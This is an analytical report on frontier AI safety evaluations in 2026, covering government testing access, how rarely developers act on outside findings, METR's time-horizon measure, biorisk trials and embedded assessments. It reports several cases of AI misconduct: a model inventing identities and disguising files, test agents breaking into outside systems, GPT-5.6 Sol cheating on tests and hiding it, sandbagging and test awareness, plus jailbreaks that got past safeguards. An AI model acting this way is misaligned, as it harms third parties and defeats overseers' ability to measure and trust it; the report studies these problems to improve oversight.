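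On October 12 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government didn't name all the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The two companies in the Politico report were Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google's cooperation doesn't show whether AISI had regained full access to their newest models.

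Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". This applies to AISI, which took years to build up its staff and software. A foreign government could make both much less useful with one request to the companies.

### Risks that begin before release

Incidents in 2026 showed that a capable model could cause trouble while its developer was still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. These incidents weaken the case for pre-deployment testing, which makes most sense if a model becomes dangerous only when customers can use it.

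AISI saw similar behaviour in one of its own capability tests, which also revealed something about how the model tended to behave. Eastern Eye reports that a Mythos model tried to install malicious software, although nobody had told it to. It invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and then rewrote files to make them look harmless. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

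In 2024 AISI suggested testing models at intervals throughout their life, for instance when a model in training beat the previous best on general benchmarks. It also recognised that evaluators might make a model more dangerous, for example by training it to perform better, and would then have to protect it accordingly.

In October 2026, AISI returned to the problem with technical guidance that set out priorities for closing the gaps that appear during training and evaluation (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

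American agencies took up the same problem that month. CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies ask developers to limit an agent's network access to an approved list, test the controls before relying on them, and have outside evaluators assess their monitoring. After an incident, work should resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk. A developer following this advice would have to secure its test environment before learning how capable the model was.

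## Do developers and governments act on what evaluations find?

Developers have delayed, restricted and shelved models after worrying results from their own tests. There is much less public evidence that they act on what outside evaluators find, and governments have rarely forced them to.

### What happened to 211 adverse findings

The best evidence on outside evaluations comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

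Many findings in such reports are neutral or reassuring, so the researchers looked for adverse ones. An adverse finding had to be empirical and concern an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, so companies can't easily call the standard unfair. The researchers counted 211 adverse findings, 179 of which also met their preset criteria for significant risk.

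They then checked whether the company had responded. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly connect it to the finding. The researchers tracked effects on policy separately, for all 211 adverse findings.

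| Outcome | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, proportionate and public company response | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| No such response | 154 of 179 | 86% |
| Documented uptake in policy | 40 of 211 | 19% |
| Binding action | 1 of 211 | 0.5% |

Some recent cases illustrate the definitions of these outcomes, though the researchers may have classified them differently or left them out.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, could count as an example of a company responding to an evaluation. OpenAI has publicly described how a CAISI team looked for new security vulnerabilities in the product, as part of a joint effort to find and fix them. If a company announces a fix this way, outsiders can see what changed and who prompted it.

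Four AI companies' replies to a recent government investigation may well be true, but they would probably not count as specific mitigations connected to a finding, because they describe general improvements. On the day the Belfer study came out, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of covert safeguard tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators got past the protections of all four in less than 12 hours each and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. All four companies replied in writing that they had been strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, which it said generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog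 Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody independent had verified this.

The same tests have had a non-binding effect on policy. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests and is the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early committee hearing on the dangers AI poses to domestic security and essential services.

The clearest example of binding action is the US government's order of June 12, 2026 on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to the law firm Steptoe, the government based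 the order on a jailbreak that got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The Commerce Department's AI lab tested the company's new safety filter. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

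### What the 86% can show

The study covers only responses that companies publicly linked to a finding, and companies may fix many more problems. They may keep quiet because announcing a fix can help attackers work out where to probe next, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own tests missed something. An engineer may also fix several weaknesses at once without recording which report prompted the work.

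People who run a test may be unable to tell whether a company has responded to it, and researchers who rely on public documents have even less evidence. During the GAO investigation, one company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. IBTimes UK reports that the auditors could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

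If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 apparently unanswered findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. For the true rate to reach 90%, they would have to have quietly dealt with 136 of them. A rate somewhere in the middle seems plausible, but the study doesn't provide enough information to determine it.

A company can also have a good reason to do nothing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond a test's specific settings. If a company investigated a finding and showed it was wrong, the company would have no mitigation to announce, and the study would record no response. Findings from the summer of 2026 also had only a few months to draw a response.

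Other features of the study could make companies look better than they are. It credits a company for a proportionate mitigation that the company has documented, even if outsiders can't check whether the mitigation works. It also covers only findings that evaluators published, so if a developer persuaded an evaluator to leave out an embarrassing result and then ignored it, the figures would not include that result.

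The policy figures also leave out actions that governments keep secret, as the White House has with its framework for testing advanced models. The count of one binding action is therefore a minimum.

The Belfer Center researchers are careful to conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. This is still a serious problem, because a hospital or government department deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know whether the developer fixed a dangerous flaw, and it can't tell if the developer doesn't disclose the fix.

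### Three release decisions

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is strong evidence that a capability evaluation can change a developer's plans. In early August 2026, the company announced that the unreleased model had done well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that the tests were internal and that OpenAI had classified its earlier systems no higher than High.

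OpenAI began to introduce controls on Astra before it could confirm the evaluation result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the model's weights among them. Anthropic had likewise applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution a year earlier.

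On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. With suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then released Astra but limited access to its most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags an action, the company may ask people using ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex to review it. If a customer's own software is using the model, the task stops.

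Axios also reports that OpenAI had been slowing the release to add safety measures, which suggests it had planned to move faster. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response to both the test and the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is hard to know how much it would have done because of the test alone. OpenAI itself judged both the test result and whether the protections were good enough.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, only to selected users, and the government soon became involved in selecting them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who got access and fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. AISI's results were a good reason to restrict the model, but Anthropic could also see what its own model could do,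 so AISI's test may not have caused the restriction.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that it had planned to release publicly in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the company shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This finding concerned the model's propensities rather than its capabilities.

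The difference between the two Astra decisions makes sense because restricting access addresses some dangers better than others. If a model is dangerous because it is good at hacking, the developer can reserve its hacking tools for trusted customers and sell the rest. If a model tends to exceed its instructions, it may do so for trusted customers too, and restricting access does not remove the problem. A developer may therefore find it easier to release a model after a bad capability result than after a bad propensity result. Capability evaluations spread faster through policy and law, but in these two cases only the propensity evaluation stopped a release.

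### Has an outside evaluation ever held back a release?

An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argued in a 2026 forum essay that evaluation work does more harm than good. He wrote that, as far as he was aware, no company had ever been forced to do anything as a result of an external evaluation. He also believed that nobody had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before release because of one.

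The Astra decisions don't refute him, because both followed internal tests. But they are only weak evidence that external tests matter less, because there are just two of them and most evaluations are internal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and traced 519 evaluations to the organisations behind them. It found that 68% were internal. If internal and external evaluations were equally likely to lead to a major decision, there would still be a 46% chance that two such decisions would both follow internal ones. This calculation is crude, since some tests matter far more than others.

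GPT-5.5 is a better test case. Before its release, AISI's experts tried to get around the protections meant to stop the model from helping with cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They also built software that applied it automatically as the model worked through a task.

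OpenAI claims to have addressed the problem before launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the company's own red-teaming campaigns, which used outside testers, confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. However, AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that it worked. If OpenAI's account is right, an outside evaluation led to tighter protections on an unreleased model. The evaluation does not appear to have delayed the release, though a delay might have given AISI time to check the fix.

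The order against Fable 5 shows that an evaluation can force a company to act, at least if discovering a jailbreak counts as an evaluation. The order came after the model's release, though, and concerned a safeguard. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This request constrained the model's rollout, but it is unclear whether any outside test prompted it.

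The essay therefore goes too far in saying that companies never have to act, since the Belfer researchers found one binding case by August 2026. What happened with GPT-5.5 also casts doubt on the claim that outside tests never constrain a model before release. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that none of these cases shows a developer postponing a release because of an outside capability evaluation.

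### Why findings go unanswered

An outside evaluator usually needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two common arrangements. In one, the developer opts in to an evaluation but can limit what the evaluator reports. In the other, the developer commissions and pays for the work, which can create a conflict of interest. Either way, the developer controls the terms, and outside evaluation depends on "the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies".

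An evaluator in this position has a reason to soften its criticism when a company ignores a finding, because it will want access to the next model. Funding adds to the problem. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that different developers use the same few outside evaluators, and that some of these evaluators receive money from the developers they help evaluate.

Confidentiality agreements can also prevent an evaluator from sharing findings with anyone who could put pressure on the company. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that METR ran its early tests under such agreements and had no formal authorisation to raise the alarm about a worrying result. She would not call that work meaningful oversight.

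The terms had improved by the time of GPT-5 in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that evaluators could publish without OpenAI's approval if they tested the released model independently. They still needed approval to publish results from pre-release testing, although METR did publish its full report. Evaluators therefore had the least freedom to publish when publicity was most likely to affect the release.

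Evaluators often have little time as well. *Key Institutional Considerations* refers to "razor-thin" deadlines. If evaluators report a serious finding a few days before a launch, the developer has to postpone it or rush a fix. A developer with customers waiting will probably rush the fix, and the evaluators may not get to test it.

Evaluators' access can also be shallow. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction. A developer can more easily dismiss a finding if the evaluator did not see the model's reasoning or the safeguards the company uses internally.

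Finally, companies' reports often leave unclear what result would count as bad. Suppose a company reports that a model scored 60% on a biology test and concludes that the risk is acceptable. If the company doesn't explain what score would have changed that conclusion, an outside evaluator who gets 75% with better elicitation hasn't clearly contradicted it, because the company can accept the new score and still call the risk acceptable.

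The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that Anthropic explain in its model cards how each evaluation relates to a specific risk and what the evaluation's limitations are. Other developers' reports would benefit from the same explanation. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit conflicts of interest and the evaluators' level of access. Readers need this information to judge how much weight to give a finding.

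### Giving someone the job of responding

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), the most detailed plan for better outside scrutiny, proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. These auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety, because a test of one model can miss dangers that arise elsewhere.

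The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the first level depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Auditors at the fourth can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they consider the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, but the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

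Several of their proposals would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving between audit and industry jobs.
- Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would see full reports, while the public could get a redacted version.
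- A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Audit conclusions would also lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to a model, so a company could not rely on an old pass.

An audit of this kind would produce findings that are harder to dismiss and deliver them to people with power over the company, but it would not by itself oblige the company to act. Brundage and colleagues rely partly on incentives, such as audit requirements in government purchasing and clearer insurance coverage for AI risks. These incentives might persuade a developer that wants government contracts, but they are weaker if a launch is worth billions.

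Parts of the plan have begun. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. This addresses AISI's worry that developers could prepare their next models for its questions. AVERI, which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, endorsed the Illinois bill that will require audits from 2028, though they will cover only compliance.

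OpenAI's May 2026 playbook focuses on what evaluators should report. They should say whether a test estimates what a model can do, measures how well its safeguards hold, or compares it with other models. They should also describe the tools and budget they used and check for anything that could distort the score.

Such details can change a finding considerably. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 corresponded to tasks that take humans roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. AISI raised models' performance on simulated networks by up to 59% when it gave them ten times as much text to work with. A developer could fairly dispute a report that left out these details, so following OpenAI's advice should make good findings more persuasive.

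The guidance places few obligations on the developer. OpenAI promises to share advice on elicitation and, where evaluators need them, records of a model's reasoning, but not to respond to findings, explain why it rejects them or postpone a release until an evaluator has checked a fix. The guidance also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate propensities, the kind of problem that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) is similarly cautious, describing outside assessment as something companies use "where appropriate" to complement their internal work.

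*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work continuously inside a company, with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if other mechanisms failed.

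With such reports, researchers could repeat the Belfer study without guessing whether a company had acted. A company could still reject every recommendation, but it would have to do so publicly.

Two early trials suggest that working inside a company helps. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had less access than they needed, since they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

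*Key Institutional Considerations* warns that embedded assessment could make it normal for evaluators to work on the company's terms and for its purposes. The danger is real while developers choose the assessors and can end the arrangement, as OpenAI can with the four organisations it invited in November. The Belfer Center researchers look instead to industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for response, remediation, verification and follow-up. A company can set up most of these voluntarily, but only a government can require remediation when the company refuses. The European Commission has had that power over the largest models since August 2026.

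## Does the payoff shrink as models become more capable?

As models become more capable, evaluations get worse at showing that a model is safe, though they can still show that one is dangerous. When models were weak, testers could make large mistakes and still correctly conclude that a model was harmless. Some models have now reached developers' thresholds for cyber and biology capabilities, or come close enough that nobody can rule it out, so the same mistakes matter much more.

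### What a failed test can show

A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given poor prompts, tools or training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Testers have no principled way to tell whether the model could have done better.

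Their clearest example comes from cyber security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. More questions would have made the original 5% estimate more precise, but it would still have greatly understated what the model could do.

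Ordinary statistics covers only part of this uncertainty. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred straight failures would lower that upper limit to about 3%. Both figures apply only to the prompts and tools that the testers used, and an attacker may find better ones.

Barnett and Thiergart say only that a failure isn't strong evidence on its own. It is still some evidence, and how strong it is depends on how far the model is from being dangerous. The model that ARC Evals tested in its early days made up its findings and deleted its own files, so better prompts would hardly have let it survive on the open internet. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of AISI's simulated network attack on average, so a moderate improvement in scaffolding could matter a great deal.

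Misuse is the easier case, because testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers will. They can use a version that doesn't refuse, or train it further for the task. But they lose this advantage if somebody steals the model's weights, or if the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a hostile state, whose abilities are secret. For a misaligned model acting on its own, testers have to bring out everything the model could do, and it may have abilities that no tester thought to look for.

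Safety buffers like the one in Anthropic's first policy assume that weaker abilities appear some time before dangerous ones. But the gap could be shorter than the time between tests, or there could be no gap, for instance if a better elicitation method improved both at the same time.

In 2026 evaluators still had no established method that could rule out a harmful ability with high confidence.

### METR's time horizon

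Tests can also stop being useful for measuring progress because models solve them. The best-known case is METR's time horizon, which became a common way to describe how fast AI was improving in 2025 and 2026.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed with a given reliability. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

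METR calculates a horizon in three steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It gives the model six attempts at each task.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and a program can score them. The people who do them start with no background on the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new contractor two hours. An employee who knew the code might be much quicker.

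Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that time horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks METR had.

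In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But by May, it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Just five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder.

METR needs more tasks, because repeating those five would add little information. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 solved about a third of them on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. If a model always solves half of all 16-hour tasks and never solves the rest, it still has about a 19% chance of solving at least four of five chosen at random, which would make it look much stronger than it is.

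The Decoder quotes METR as saying that the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. So METR might notice a very large jump, but it can't tell whether progress has sped up moderately. A developer would need to know that to judge how soon it must have protections ready.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human time. If METR wanted 50 new 32-hour tasks, each completed by two people, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled work, or about 20 months for one person working full time. The total would be higher if some attempts failed, as they often do.

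### Three answers for one model

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had a different problem. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) scored these attempts:

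| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the attempts that involved cheating.

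Each method has a good argument for it. The usual method counts cheating as failure because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have managed the task honestly if it had tried, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Finding a hidden flaw in a test is also a skill that matters for cyber security. The model's propensity to cheat therefore made the measurement of its capability unreliable.

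METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement seems reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers, and outside evaluators are supposed to make that unnecessary.

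### Harder tests, slower scoring

On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were weaker at those that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

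These tests leave models plenty of room to improve, so they may stay useful longer than the old ones. But METR's researchers had to read and score the proposed evaluations themselves, which is slower than running a program and leaves more room for disagreement. Evaluators who extend the life of their tests this way lose some of the speed that made evaluations attractive.

Just making the tasks longer doesn't keep the measure useful for long. Newsroom America says that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, adding tasks twice as long as the current longest would keep it useful for about four more months. Rapid growth also makes old results less reliable. If a developer tests every six months, the interval Anthropic adopted after its first year, the horizon could nearly triple between tests.

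Some critics think the measure errs in the other direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that charts like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, which show that the length of task models could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

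METR agrees with much of this. It warns that real work is messier than its tasks. It has also found that models do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that an AI will soon do years of research by itself. It is less reassuring about misuse, because attackers can pick the tasks that models are good at. Hacking may be one of them, since a program can check whether an exploit works. A model could therefore be poor at research but dangerously good at hacking, and a single time horizon would be misleading about at least one of those abilities.

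### Laboratory trials and their shelf life

In biology, the most realistic tests are laboratory trials with people, but they take a long time. In the 153-person trial that found no significant benefit from AI, the organisation Active Site randomly assigned novices to work with or without models from mid-2025. It published the results in February 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out that same month. On METR's measure, the length of task that the best models could complete had risen from about 3 hours to 12 since August. The models in the trial were clearly out of date, though METR's tasks involve software, so the increase doesn't mean that models had become four times as helpful in a laboratory.

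SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends cheaper tests on these grounds. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, ranks evidence in four tiers: theoretical arguments, evaluations run on a computer, trials with people, and actual attacks or near misses. Each tier is more convincing than the last, but waiting for the fourth could be catastrophic.

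Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A trial with enough participants costs millions. SecureBio thinks researchers might repeat such a trial every year, but not for each new model. It considers the Active Site trial the only one so far that was large enough, though even that trial could have missed a doubling.

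A trial can also falsely reassure readers if researchers get the design slightly wrong, such as by choosing the wrong participants or setting a task that is too hard for both groups. Readers may then conclude that there is no risk when, as SecureBio puts it, "this design can't see the risk".

SecureBio proposes combining human trials with benchmarks. Researchers would record how trial participants used the AI and note where it helped and where it didn't. They would then write benchmark questions about those same steps and test each new model on them. If a new model warns users about a common mistake that an older model didn't mention, the new model is probably more useful to a novice. Vaccine researchers do something similar when they measure an immune response instead of waiting to see who falls ill.

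This would be a much better use of an expensive trial than a single verdict that soon goes out of date. One reader of the essay thought it would require many assumptions and was unlikely to give a clear answer, which seems right. Benchmarks could also become worse at predicting real help if developers trained their models on similar questions. SecureBio has an interest in benchmarks, but it lists their faults at length, including that a developer could suppress a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability while the ability itself kept growing.

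Another reader pointed out that a positive result stays informative longer than a negative one. If a model clearly helps novices, its more capable successors presumably do too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards hold. The Active Site result was negative, so it is weak evidence about later models.

SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can help rule out a danger, since a model that does badly when properly tested probably lacks the knowledge. This works for weaker models, but not for Anthropic's best models, which already pass most of its quick biology tests.

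### Models that know they are being tested

Both cheap and expensive tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. Sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance that Barnes warned about, depends on this ability. A model could also use it to hide bad tendencies by behaving unusually well on a propensity evaluation.

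Models' awareness of being tested is already affecting evaluation results. When Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. This doesn't prove that either model changed its behaviour to mislead anyone, since a model can notice a test without acting differently. But testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

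To reveal a dangerous ability that a model may be hiding, testers can make their scenarios more realistic or train the model on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this training needs examples of success. It might expose hidden knowledge of familiar software flaws, but it would be much less useful for a type of attack that no human had discovered. A more capable model is more likely to know such an attack.

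GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its cheating in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring of the model's internal use caught relevant incidents, which OpenAI shared. This reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to catch worse tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

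METR's point is better read as an argument about what evidence is missing than as a claim that no result would count as good news. A well-behaved model may have learned better values or better concealment, and its test answers may look the same either way. To tell the difference, an evaluator would want to know how the model was trained and what the developer's monitoring had recorded. METR says it can't check this in an ordinary pre-deployment test because it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

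### What happens before release

Pre-deployment tests also come too late for some risks, as Barnes argued. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that training a powerful misaligned model and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control before anyone ran a final test.

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, shows how little of this a normal evaluation covers. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR didn't try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

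The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three other Anthropic models, all unreleased, the first of which finished training in July. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These estimates are informal, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the pre-deployment test did not cover the models with the largest effect on AI research.

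In the summer of 2026, testing itself caused harm. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations. A similar case at Meta was reported in August. Charnock and colleagues attribute the Anthropic and Meta incidents to badly configured test environments that let the models reach the internet.

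This also disrupted the companies' own work. OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations, which was a sensible precaution but reduced outside scrutiny of the abilities that had just caused the damage.

Testing capable models involves a trade-off between realism and security. A realistic test environment, with working networks and many tools, gives better evidence of what a model can do and is harder to recognise as a test, but it also gives the model more ways to cause harm if the isolation fails. A tightly sealed environment is safer, but a model may behave differently there or have no chance to show what it can do. Evaluators can build environments that are both realistic and secure, but doing so takes more time and money. AISI was still setting out priorities for closing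 these gaps in October 2026.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the AI company, are the main response to risks that outside tests miss. METR ran the first one at Anthropic in March 2026.

One of the weaknesses it found shows why location matters. A flaw in how Anthropic's software labelled its agents' activity could make the company much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a copy of its systems for outsiders to test, but developers change their systems constantly. Charnock and colleagues argue that such a copy would be hard to keep up to date and that outsiders would struggle to check its accuracy.

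They also think working on site can be safer for the developer. A remote evaluator who needs deep access has to log in over the internet with credentials that a thief could steal. In an office, the company can supply the computers, record what evaluators look at and control what they take away. Evaluators will still overhear things, so developers may want a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners face a one-year restriction of this kind.

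Legal risk may be harder to manage. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered the company to hand over a security consultant's report. A court could similarly order an AI developer to hand over what an embedded evaluator writes. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them, which is a good argument for requiring every company to take part.

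There is also a shortage of people who can do the work. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from pre-deployment tests and research to embedded assessments. A model released during an embedded assessment might therefore get less outside testing than it would have before.

METR's next assessment at Anthropic was much larger. Four researchers spent 11 weeks there studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, which a pre-deployment test of a single model could not have shown. They found that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

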